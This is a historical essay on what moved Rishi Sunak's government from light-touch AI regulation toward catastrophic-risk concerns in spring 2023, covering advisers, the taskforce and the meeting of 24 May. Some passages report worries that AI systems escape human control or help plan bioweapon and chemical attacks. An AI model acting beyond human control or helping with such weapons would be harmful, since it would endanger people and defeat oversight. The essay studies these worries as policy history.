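# What moved Rishi Sunak towards catastrophic AI risk in spring 2023

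## What changed in British AI policy between March and June 2023

Rishi Sunak was the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024, and had earlier been chancellor of the exchequer, or finance minister. He made economic growth one of his government's five priorities. In February 2023 he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under Michelle Donelan, which took charge of artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Public interest in AI was rising fast because OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

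Between late March and mid-June 2023 the government changed how it talked about the dangers of AI. In March Donelan told Parliament that it was too early to regulate the most general AI models. Less than eleven weeks later Sunak told a London technology conference that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks, and by then he had called a world summit on AI safety. These were catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack. The most extreme are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

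### The white paper of 29 March

On 29 March 2023, Donelan presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out the UK government's proposed policy. Its central rule was "Regulating the use – not the technology", which meant that regulators would look at what a system does in a particular setting and what could go wrong there. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop needs lighter treatment than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Ministers declined to class all critical infrastructure as high risk, because some uses of AI there, such as spotting surface scratches on machinery, pose little danger. They also wanted regulators to weigh what society loses when nobody uses AI where it could help.

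Existing regulators would each apply five principles to AI in their own field: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected later, when parliamentary time allowed, to legally require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but would not do so if the voluntary scheme worked. They ruled out creating a new AI regulator.

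The white paper set out the settled British view, most of which Sunak's government had inherited. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) find the white paper's rule about uses in a policy paper of July 2022, and they trace the preference for narrow regulation back to 2017. Their paper, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, is a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and people can use for many purposes. They fit the scheme poorly because rules about uses work best when a system has one use and one regulator. The UK government conceded that large language models, the foundation models that work with text, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product other firms had built on it. Even so, it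 judged specific regulation of foundation models "premature".

Ministers argued mainly that early rules might stifle innovation, keep firms from adopting AI and distort a thriving British industry. They also said that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do, and that the government wanted better evidence before it chose any statute. The government relied here on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the outgoing chief scientific adviser, who had warned against rushing to regulate. Ministers also argued that the law would hamper innovation if it put too much responsibility on the firms that make foundation models, when other people decide how to use them.

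The argument from ignorance also counts against relying on existing regulators, since a government that does not know what the models can do cannot know that those regulators will cope. The rule about uses is also weak on catastrophic risk, because it assumes that harm arises when somebody applies a model to a task. People who fear a loss of control, or the theft of a dangerous model, worry about what a system can do before any customer uses it, and regulators of medicines or consumer credit have no reason to examine that.

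Ministers promised to make large language models "a core focus" of their monitoring. They also floated one measure specific to these models, a possible requirement that developers report the computing power they use to train models above a certain size. The white paper's consultation asked for views on the idea.

In a box about a proposed central team for assessing risks, the white paper also gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do most of what people can) and AI biosecurity risks as examples of risks with high impact but low probability. Its illustrative list of AI harms, much nearer the front, instead covered deepfake pornography, unfair credit scoring, bad advice from a chatbot, disinformation and phishing. Officials therefore knew of the extreme scenarios before April 2023 but had classed them as unlikely. This doesn't explain how the subject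 reached the prime minister's own speeches.

### The official words in order

The government's own pages fix most of the dates. Press reports supply two remarks that ministers made away from a prepared text.

- 15 March: In Jeremy Hunt's *Spring Budget 2023 speech* (2023) the chancellor promised to "strengthen our position in artificial intelligence" and committed around £900 million to a supercomputer. He spoke of no danger from AI.
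- 29 March: In the white paper, ministers called regulatory action on foundation models "premature".
- About 19 April: Hunt told a Politico event "we have to win the race", according to HuffPost UK's *Jeremy Hunt Dismisses Fears AI Will Lead To Mass Jobs Losses* (2023).
- 24 April: In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak and Donelan announced money for a Foundation Model Taskforce to ensure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models.
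- 18 May: Sunak told reporters travelling with him in Japan that AI needed "guardrails", in a Press Association report that ran as LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023).
- 24 May: Sunak and the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), on risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".
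- 7 June: In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, Sunak announced an autumn meeting on "the most significant risks from AI".
- 12 June: In Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) he declared that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".
- 18 June: In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers named as chair an investor who had criticised the race to advanced AI, and said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research".

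The Guardian placed Hunt's remark about the race in the March budget, but the speech as he delivered it has no such line. City AM's *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses* puts the words at the same Politico event in April, where an interviewer asked Hunt whether he agreed with Elon Musk's call for a pause in AI development. He granted that people could use the technology badly and said Britain should be "super smart" about regulating it, but he did not think any country could opt out. The correction moves the start of the change later, because three weeks after the white paper the second most powerful minister in the government was still talking about AI as a contest to win.

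Sunak's remarks in Japan are the first sign of a change, though a faint one. The Press Association called them a hardening in tone, but the dangers in its report were disinformation and harm to jobs, and Sunak presented safety and guardrails as existing policy, saying this "has been our regulatory approach". Six days later, a statement that carried his name used the word "existential". It recorded only that he and the company chiefs had discussed such threats, and gave no view on how likely they were.

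By 7 June the government was using the warnings as grounds for action. When it announced the summit, it noted that dozens of experts had, the week before, compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. On 12 June Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers ranging from undermining "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all". He was still reporting other people's fears and gave no estimate of the risk himself.

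Safety was not the main subject of that speech either. Sunak talked first about growth, start-ups, tax, visas and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, and he closed with Charles Babbage, the Victorian computing pioneer whose difference engine the Treasury had funded. The prime minister's office pitched the speech the same way in the UK government press release *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), which opened with a promise to make Britain the best place in the world for technology businesses. The safety passage was new, but it sat inside an argument about growth that Sunak had been making all year.

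### The taskforce's change of purpose

The taskforce is better evidence of a change than any speech because the government committed money to it. Ministers first announced it in March, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of British foreign and security policy, and the white paper already included it in plans to build national capability. In a press release on 24 April, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce and described its work in more detail. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying them for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and justified the spending with economic forecasts, including a claim that wide adoption of such systems could triple the rate of national productivity growth.

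In April, Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems "the greatest capability we can develop", because, she said, the public and business needed to trust the technology before they would adopt it. Safety in that sense is close to product quality, since a hospital, for example, will not buy a model that invents drug doses.

In June Sunak presented the same £100 million as safety funding, telling the London conference that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He announced no new money, and seven weeks earlier the fund had been for infrastructure and procurement. The taskforce's remit changed too. According to the appointment notice of 18 June, it would now examine the risks surrounding AI, carry out safety research in the run-up to the summit and inform work on international guardrails. The UK government still referred to opportunity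 and public confidence, but its description of the taskforce no longer included the pilots in public services.

Sunak's other concrete announcement on 12 June was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This did depart from the government's own rule of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology, because testing a model before release means examining the model itself. The promise was voluntary and vague. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team there was still trying to work out what the phrase meant. Officials later asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but dropped the request when the companies refused.

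### What stayed the same

The government introduced no AI bill that spring and did not withdraw the white paper. In the joint statement of 24 May, it defended its "agile" response "as outlined in our AI White Paper" a few lines before mentioning existential threats. It still cited the white paper as part of its strategy when it announced Hogarth's appointment. None of the June announcements took up compulsory reporting of computing power, the only proposal in the white paper that would have put a legal duty on the makers of the largest models.

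On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and executives published a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The next day, in the New Statesman article *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". He wrote that it was still cautious about giving AI rules the force of law or setting up a new regulator, for fear of stifling the industry.

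Britain's caution about regulating AI outlasted Sunak. He turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute in autumn 2023 and held his summit, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain, unlike the European Union, did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to do so but had not by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues were writing.

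The government added to its AI policy without reversing it. The rule about uses stayed in force at home, but the government also gained a research body that studied models for danger, a diplomatic project and a prime minister willing to talk about extreme risks. The taskforce comes closest to a reversal, since its money and leadership went to a purpose that had been secondary in April. Someone could argue that the new policy followed from the old one, because the white paper had said the government knew too little about foundation models to regulate them, and testing them is a sensible way to learn more. That would explain the testing, but not why it became urgent in May or why the prime minister took it over from the science department.

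Parts of the package were also several years old. Ritchie and colleagues recall that a House of Lords committee proposed as early as 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, told the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 closed with a section proposing future work on catastrophic dangers. A minister in 2023 could therefore have proposed a summit or mentioned extinction without getting either idea from an outsider.

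### Four questions for judging influence

When the Guardian reported the change of tone in May 2023, Downing Street declined to say what had prompted it. Anyone looking for the causes has to infer them from dates, documents and the later accounts of people who were there. Many of those people had reasons to claim they had influenced the change, and others had reasons to allege that someone else had.

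- Did the message reach Sunak or one of his advisers? A newspaper essay or an open letter may be famous without any evidence that the prime minister read it. A meeting, a briefing or an adviser who passed the text on is much better evidence.
- Did it come before the change? The answer depends on which change. A warning from late May cannot account for the taskforce's funding in April, though it might account for the language of 7 June. Announcements also lag behind decisions. By TIME's account Sunak was already inviting the company chiefs to his summit on 24 May, two weeks before he announced it. If that is right, the experts' warning that the government cited in June came too late to have prompted the summit.
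- Does a decision carry its content? Influence is easier to believe when a government adopts something specific, such as a named institution, a demand for access to models or an unusual phrase. A general concern for safety could have come from almost anywhere in the spring of 2023, and the House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit five years earlier.
- Does a participant credit it? Testimony from someone in the room can settle what dates and documents leave open. It is also the evidence most open to vanity and hindsight, and it counts for more when the witness gives the credit to somebody else.

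## The advisers inside Downing Street, from James Phillips to Matt Clifford

Three advisers with contacts at the AI companies brought warnings about advanced AI to the centre of British government. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, worked in No 10, the prime minister's office, under Boris Johnson. Henry de Zoete and Matt Clifford, both entrepreneurs, advised Sunak.

### How technical advice reaches a prime minister

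A prime minister usually relies on others to explain technical questions. Officials in a department write a paper, civil servants in his private office decide when he sees it, and his special advisers, who are political appointees, add their own view. He can also consult the government's chief scientific adviser and committees of outside experts on scientific matters. Officials have usually controlled most of this advice. In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation of AI in Westminster (Dunn, 2026), a former senior civil servant said that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials" because the civil service had a "monopoly on advice".

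The system was poorly equipped to advise on foundation models. Dunn's interviewees described a new technology department whose staff went for months without an office, email addresses or equipment. More than half a dozen public bodies competed to lead on the subject, and none could tell other departments what to do about it. The official advisory system drew on professors and vice-chancellors rather than people who had worked at technology companies. Most of these complaints come from anonymous insiders, some of whom were competing for the same money and staff, so they are probably exaggerated. The complaint about professors matters most, because a handful of private companies had built the leading models and outside academics knew little about unreleased versions.

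Clifford told Time in 2024 that governments had long had ways of communicating with each other, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and ...". An adviser who could telephone the head of an AI company could therefore tell a prime minister things that the civil service could not, and had unusual power to decide whose hopes and fears the prime minister heard.

### James Phillips and the warnings before ChatGPT

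Dominic Cummings led the pro-Brexit Vote Leave campaign and was Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 until November 2020. He wanted to break the officials' monopoly. On his first day in No 10 he wore a T-shirt with the logo of OpenAI, then a little-known company, and on the first working day of 2020 he advertised for "weirdos and misfits" with scientific or technical skills. He also wanted a new data science team, 10DS, to inform ministers directly, so that a prime minister could check a department's claims against the figures.

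Phillips was one of the first recruits. He told Dunn that he had expected to find "deep competence" behind the political circus, but found that people with technical expertise were outnumbered and often missing.

James Phillips recalled in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team often spoke to researchers who were building AI systems. The researchers believed they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than public discussion suggested. Some were frightened of their own work. They did not know how to control the technology, and their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict. Phillips did not name the researchers, and he dated the conversations only to his time in No 10.

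The accounts of whom Phillips told are less detailed. Dunn reports that in 2021 Phillips warned a group of MPs that AI models could carry somebody else's politics, and got the reply "What's AI?" That warning was about foreign or corporate influence over what chatbots tell people, not about mass deaths or a loss of human control. Dunn's article is about that kind of influence, which may be why it includes this part of the conversation. The story is poor evidence that anybody in Parliament heard about catastrophic risk from Phillips in 2021.

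Phillips fared little better with scientists in government. In July 2023 The Spectator published *‘We need to be terrified for our lives’* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a conversation between Phillips and Eliezer Yudkowsky, head of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies go on as they are. Phillips said that senior government science advisers "don't seem to get" what companies such as OpenAI were trying to build, so the problem had continued after ChatGPT's release.

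Phillips gave several reasons why such warnings failed to take hold:

- Engineers can show a minister the blueprint of a nuclear reactor and explain how it will behave. Nobody could do that for a large AI model, so policymakers found the danger hard to picture.
- People often dismissed the worry as eccentric.
- Security officials thought about China and did not regard a company like OpenAI as the main threat.
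- "Politics is driven by events", he told Yudkowsky, and reason comes second.

The last of these is probably the main reason. Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, warnings about advanced AI rested on what some researchers privately believed, and ministers had nothing to look at. Phillips had also lost his patron when Cummings left in late 2020, and the pandemic was taking up most of Downing Street's attention.

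Johnson's National AI Strategy of 2021 did propose future work on catastrophic dangers. Phillips took no credit for that passage in either of his Spectator pieces. Neither he nor Dunn describes a conversation between Phillips and Sunak, who was chancellor for most of 2020 and all of 2021.

In some of his testimony, Phillips also reads later concerns back into earlier decisions. In *Mind games*, which appeared days before Sunak's summit, he wrote that concern over the speed of AI progress lay behind the £100 million taskforce, and that the government hoped it would find out what to do about superintelligence. That fits the taskforce's remit in June, but the April announcement was about infrastructure and pilots in public services. He also wanted much more than the government gave: an audit of each new generation of models before release, an independent body to judge the risks, limits on the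 computing power used in training, and "kill switches". In June 2023 Sunak settled for a voluntary promise of access from three companies. Phillips had heard the researchers' fears earlier than almost anybody in British politics, but no decision of that spring can be traced to him with any confidence.

### Henry de Zoete and the warning given to the White House

De Zoete came from the same circle. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove, the education secretary, from 2010 to 2013 and later digital director of Vote Leave. He worked closely with Cummings in both jobs, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). In between and afterwards he ran businesses that helped households save money. One of them, Look After My Bills, was in Y Combinator's 2018 class, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Y Combinator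 is a Silicon Valley investor that trains and funds young companies, and Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, was then running it. This is probably what Dunn means when he writes that de Zoete had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley.

According to Dunn, when de Zoete arrived in No 10 he went to see Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant. He told Case that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently sent executives to warn the White House that they could not fully explain their own models' behaviour or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to receive the same briefing.

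Of the stories about these advisers, this one comes closest to showing a warning that entered government and had an effect. It has a named messenger, a named recipient, a specific message and a practical result. Case was also well placed to make others pay attention, unlike a group of MPs in 2021. Dunn does not attribute the story to anybody, but Case may be the source, since he spoke to Dunn on the record for other parts of the article. The story deserves more caution if it came from de Zoete than if it came from Case, a witness who was crediting somebody else. Dunn published it three years after the events and did not say who attended the briefing or whether Sunak was there.

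In the white paper, ministers had treated ignorance about foundation models as a reason to wait for evidence before regulating. The executives' message was that the people who made the models shared this ignorance, which makes waiting look less prudent. A regulator gains little by leaving the matter to developers if they cannot predict what their own systems will do. Clifford later gave MPs almost exactly this argument as the reason for the summit, when he spoke of "powerful systems whose capabilities surprised their creators". But AI researchers were making the same point in public by the spring of 2023, so the resemblance does not prove that the argument came from de Zoete's briefing.

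The date of de Zoete's appointment is uncertain. Dunn dates his arrival in Downing Street to 2022. The government's own biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, and Trendall gives the same years and adds that it was a civil service post. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* dates the end of the job to July 2024, the month Sunak lost office. The official date of 2023 is the better one. The confusion may have arisen because de Zoete had been a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board since 2020. That department supports the prime minister and was Case's base, so de Zoete could have approached Case in 2022 before he had a job in No 10.

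How important the episode looks depends on which year it happened. On 4 May 2023 the White House held a well-publicised meeting with the chiefs of four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If de Zoete was referring to that visit, he went to Case in May, and the "same briefing" may have been Sunak's meeting with the company chiefs on 24 May or part of the preparation for it. He would then have helped to arrange the meeting after which the government first used the word "existential" in a statement with Sunak's name on it.

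Dunn's order of events suggests an earlier visit, because he places the briefing before a session in early 2023 at which Altman played Sunak a deepfake of the prime minister's voice. If so, the companies' warning would have made officials aware of the problem without changing the policy, since the white paper published afterwards still called regulation of foundation models premature. But Dunn's date for the appointment is doubtful, so his sequence is not enough to date the visit.

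De Zoete's role later in 2023 is clearer. He led the government's work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 he was the UK's co-lead negotiator for the follow-up summit in Seoul. After a spell on a health department working group, he returned to the technology department in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. In August the government made him director of the AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute. His career after May 2023 shows that Sunak trusted him to carry out the policy. It is weaker evidence of who persuaded Sunak to adopt it, because Sunak would have needed someone to do the work even if he had already made up his mind.

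### Matt Clifford and the design of the taskforce

Clifford had studied at Cambridge and MIT and worked at the consultancy McKinsey. In 2011 he co-founded Entrepreneur First, which recruits talented people, helps them start technology companies and invests in those companies. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA was Cummings's idea, so Clifford too partly owed his place in government to the reforms of 2020, though unlike the other two he had not worked for Cummings.

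Clifford reached the AI companies through his investors. According to an Observer profile carried by Magzter, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early supporter of OpenAI, showed him an early AI tool. Clifford's first thought was to text his wife to ask what their children would do, and his second was to ask whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments. Hoffman had not. Clifford then used contacts at ARIA to arrange a meeting between Altman and Sunak, who was not yet prime minister.

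Access to the companies does not seem to have been enough to alarm Sunak. Several people told the Observer that the demonstration at that meeting impressed him but that he did not immediately see what it implied, and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT caught him off guard. Although he had met the head of OpenAI before most heads of government had heard of the company, his government spent its first months talking about AI mainly as a source of growth.

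After ChatGPT's release, the government relied on Clifford. He writes on his website that he "led the design work" for the taskforce, and Time also credits him with helping to design it in the spring of 2023. Ministers had at first asked him for industrial advice. Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, interviewed him soon after his appointment and described the job as advising on how foundation models could support the British economy. The interview covered whether Britain should have its own "sovereign capabilities" in AI, a phrase also used in the press release of 24 April.

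The records from April suggest that the government first commissioned a plan to catch up in AI. Clifford, who designed it, knew the companies well and took the dangers seriously. When ministers wanted a safety body in June, they already had an institution with money and freedom from ordinary Whitehall procedures, and Clifford could explain why it should test models. His work therefore made the change easy to carry out. It is harder to say whether he also proposed it, because no published account records what he told Sunak in private between March and May.

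Clifford has been modest about his own influence. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China, he attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was a limited window in which to act. He also said that DeepMind's presence in Britain had been very significant, partly because it gave politicians access to Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief. His modesty is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adviser who praises the judgement of the prime minister he served is partly being polite, and Clifford had no reason to say that others had persuaded Sunak.

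Clifford gave his fullest explanation to MPs on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much. Models that cost more to build were more capable, but nobody could predict which abilities they would have, and almost anyone would be able to use them, including people who wished to do harm.

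He called this moment the "calm before the storm" and said Sunak had made the observation "in the summer". The argument would lead a cautious minister to want the models tested before release even if he thought the talk of a machine takeover was fantasy. That may be why it persuaded people inside a government that had rated existential risk as low-probability only months earlier. It is also an argument an investor would naturally make, since it starts from money and timing.

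### The TalkTV interview of 5 June

On 5 June 2023 Clifford appeared on the TalkTV programme *First Edition*. Much of the conversation was about the extinction warning that scientists and executives had published six days earlier. The fullest surviving report, from the Press Association news agency, appeared in The Irish Times as *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

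He made several separate claims.

Clifford said people could already use AI to devise "new recipes for bio weapons" and to mount large-scale cyber attacks, and he called these near-term dangers "pretty scary".

He said such threats "could kill many humans – not all humans", given where he expected models to be in two years' time. He separately put the idea that computers would surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

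He thought the signatories were worried about what would happen once people created "a new species", an intelligence greater than their own. When the interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero".

Matt Clifford said the priority was to learn how to control the models "because right now we don't". He wanted global regulation because he thought national rules would not be enough.

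He also talked about curing diseases, raising productivity and reaching a carbon-neutral economy.

The two-year figure thus applied both to a judgement that people might soon be able to do terrible things with AI and to an estimate of when AI might overtake human intelligence, which Clifford said was at the optimistic end. The coverage conflated the two. The Independent's headline, *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, quoted him but left out the human attacker, so AI itself seemed to do the killing. RNA News, in a reposted story, based its headline, *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*, on the estimate that Clifford had called bullish. Verdict, a business technology site, said that society might have "just two years to save the world". It also reported that he had put the chance of humanity's extinction at "zero", the opposite of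 what he had said.

Clifford responded on Twitter that the short- and long-term risks were real and that it was right "to think hard and urgently" about reducing them, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), he also said that the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. His complaint is fair insofar as the headlines turned a possibility into a forecast. But in making it he did not withdraw anything he had said on air, and "could kill many humans" was his own phrase.

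In June 2023, Matt Clifford told viewers that people could already use AI to make new recipes for bioweapons. In November he told MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and he listed the end-to-end planning of a biological attack among the "open questions" that testing would have to answer. The two statements are compatible if a recipe is only a small part of an attack. James Phillips, in *Mind games*, mentioned a system that took a few hours to rediscover banned chemical warfare agents and suggest 40,000 further toxic candidates, but a list of candidates is still a long way from a weapon. Even so, a viewer of the June interview would not have come away thinking that the present risk was low.

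Reporters described Clifford as an adviser to Sunak, and some as a No 10 adviser, but his role in June was to advise on the taskforce. He told MPs in November that he had joined the technology department only ten weeks before, to prepare the summit as the prime minister's representative. So the interview gave the views of an influential outsider with a government brief, rather than announcing Sunak's position.

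Clifford's television interview cannot have caused the change in Sunak's language, because the joint statement about "existential threats" came out twelve days earlier, on 24 May. The interview is unlikely to have prompted the summit either. By the time The Independent reported the reaction to it, Politico had already reported that Sunak wanted to host a summit in the autumn, and he was about to leave for Washington to press Joe Biden on a global AI watchdog and an international research body, a programme that governments do not usually put together in two days.

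The interview seems more likely to have been a product of the new mood. Sunak's statement in May and the experts' warning had made it respectable for a government adviser to discuss extinction in public. No 10 does not appear to have planned the interview, because the rest of the government did not take the same line. On 6 June Paul Scully, the minister for the digital economy, told a conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was doing. The prime minister's spokesman spoke of guardrails and opportunities and said the government was "not complacent".

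The same day, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, wrote in protest to Chloe Smith, who was standing in as technology secretary. As a member of the government's AI Council and interim chair of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, he held the kind of post through which ministers normally get scientific advice. Lawrence (2023) supported the white paper and its reliance on existing regulators, and warned ministers "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He did not name Clifford, and his complaint was about the wider public debate. The next day the government announced its summit.

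His letter shows that the official experts disagreed, though it arrived too late to affect that announcement and so doesn't prove that ministers weighed his view and rejected it. If Sunak had wanted reassurance, he could have found an eminent professor to provide it, so his choice of advisers is part of the explanation. He put Clifford and de Zoete in charge of the summit, and both had come to the subject through the AI companies and their investors.

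### Clifford's ties to the AI companies

Critics have seen those connections as a conflict of interest. Entrepreneur First's backers include Hoffman and Hassabis, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, and Hoffman joined a $12.4 million funding round in 2017. So when Hassabis met Sunak on 24 May as head of Google DeepMind, he was an investor in the company Clifford chaired, and Clifford was helping to design the public body that would later test Google DeepMind's models. Clifford stepped down as Entrepreneur First's chief executive in 2023, according to ITPro, but stayed on as its chair.

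A stake of that kind does not show which way Clifford would lean. The large AI companies might gain from strict rules that small rivals could not afford to follow, or from a friendly regime that asked little of them. Entrepreneur First made its money from new companies, which have the most to fear from licensing. The stronger objection is that investors and founders could put their view of AI to an adviser who was a friend or business partner, while a trade union or a civil rights group could not. That would favour the companies' view of the danger even if Clifford was scrupulous.

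In November 2023 Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked him why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute. He replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He also said that it was not his job to speak for Microsoft and Google, and that he sat on the other side of the table from them.

Part of his evidence supports him. He argued that companies could not properly test their own models for threats to national security, because they lacked the secret knowledge, and that commercial pressure would tempt them to cut the testing short. Both are reasons to limit the companies' discretion. But the agreement he had helped to negotiate was voluntary, and he admitted that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". He also told the committee that the government had not asked for full access to the models' weights, because it did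 not need them to run the tests. TIME reported that officials did ask and the companies refused, but its account does not make clear whether the request came before or after his evidence.

Clifford's financial interests came up again under Labour, in a parliamentary question after Keir Starmer made him his adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered that Clifford was a direct appointment in an unpaid role (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025). He left the post in the summer of 2025.

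In early September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science and technology committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", and Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA within days. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported the Guardian's competing account that senior MPs had forced him out.

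Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair transition to AI, made the harshest criticism of Clifford's move to Anthropic in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He accused Clifford of turning from "sovereign gamekeeper" to "international poacher", and complained that British start-ups would now compete with a lobbyist who had every senior politician's phone number. Darling wanted a compulsory cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies affected by their policies. According to Darling, Clifford replied that nobody had asked him to resign, and had agreed to stay for six months as interim chair.

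Sunak himself had by then taken an advisory role at Anthropic. The job Clifford took three years later is weak evidence about the events of 2023, because it cannot show that he expected it when he advised on the taskforce. His company already had its investors in 2023, however, and he had something to tell the government partly because one of them, Hoffman, had shown him the technology he then wanted ministers to see.

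## The AI company chiefs and the meeting of 24 May

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies were building the most capable foundation models of the time. Sunak later said the meeting led to his summit on AI safety, so it is at least as likely as any other contact to have changed his mind. The published accounts differ about who warned whom, and in the most detailed one Sunak asks about a document that was not published until the following week.

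### Contacts before the meeting

Sunak had met Altman through Matt Clifford before becoming prime minister. Dunn reports another session in early 2023, at which Altman played Sunak a deepfake of his own voice. Dunn adds that Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and understood that people found this technology weird and frightening. The deepfake illustrated the risk of fraud and disinformation, but it was not evidence that people might lose control of machines. It may still have made Sunak readier to believe the companies' other warnings, since he had heard what their software could do.

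Dunn names no source for the story and dates it only to "early 2023". The UK government's log of the prime minister's meetings with outside organisations, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), lists OpenAI only once, on 24 May. So either Altman gave the demonstration before April, or officials did not log it, or Dunn misdated something that happened on 24 May. The phrase "early 2023" fits the months before April best. In that case, Sunak probably heard the deepfake before his ministers published the white paper, and it did not change their policy.

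According to Dunn, Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn gives no month, but a likely date is 24 April, when, according to the log, Sunak met DeepMind to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (the most capable models) and Britain's role in developing it. Officials recorded only the company's name, but a London company would normally send its chief to see the prime minister. Sunak was therefore discussing these risks in private on the day his government announced the taskforce's £100 million, a month before he put his name to a statement about them.

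His other technology meetings in April were about business. On 4 April he discussed the future of AI in Britain with Greylock Partners, the Californian investment firm where Clifford's backer Reid Hoffman was a partner. A week later he discussed investment with Andreessen Horowitz, another Californian investment firm. Officials noted no discussion of risk at either meeting. The briefing Henry de Zoete arranged for the British government may have been one of these meetings with the labs or a separate session for officials.

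### Three accounts of 24 May

The government and the chiefs issued a joint statement on the day of the meeting, and all three companies presumably had to agree to the wording. TIME published a fuller account in January 2025, for which its reporter spoke to two people with knowledge of the meeting. Sunak gave his own account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons. By then Sunak was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic.

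| Account | Who raised the risks | What the chiefs said | The summit | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement (UK government) | Sunak and the chiefs "discussed" them | They would work with the government and its taskforce | No mention | No mention, though the labs were considering "voluntary actions" |
| TIME | Sunak, to the chiefs' surprise | No reply to his questions reported | Sunak invited the chiefs to it during the meeting | Each chief agreed to give access before release |
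| Sunak in Tools and Weapons | The chiefs, who had come to warn him | Models were improving faster than they had expected, and leaders should prepare for new risks | Sunak told his team the next day that he wanted one | An agreement that he credits to the summit itself |

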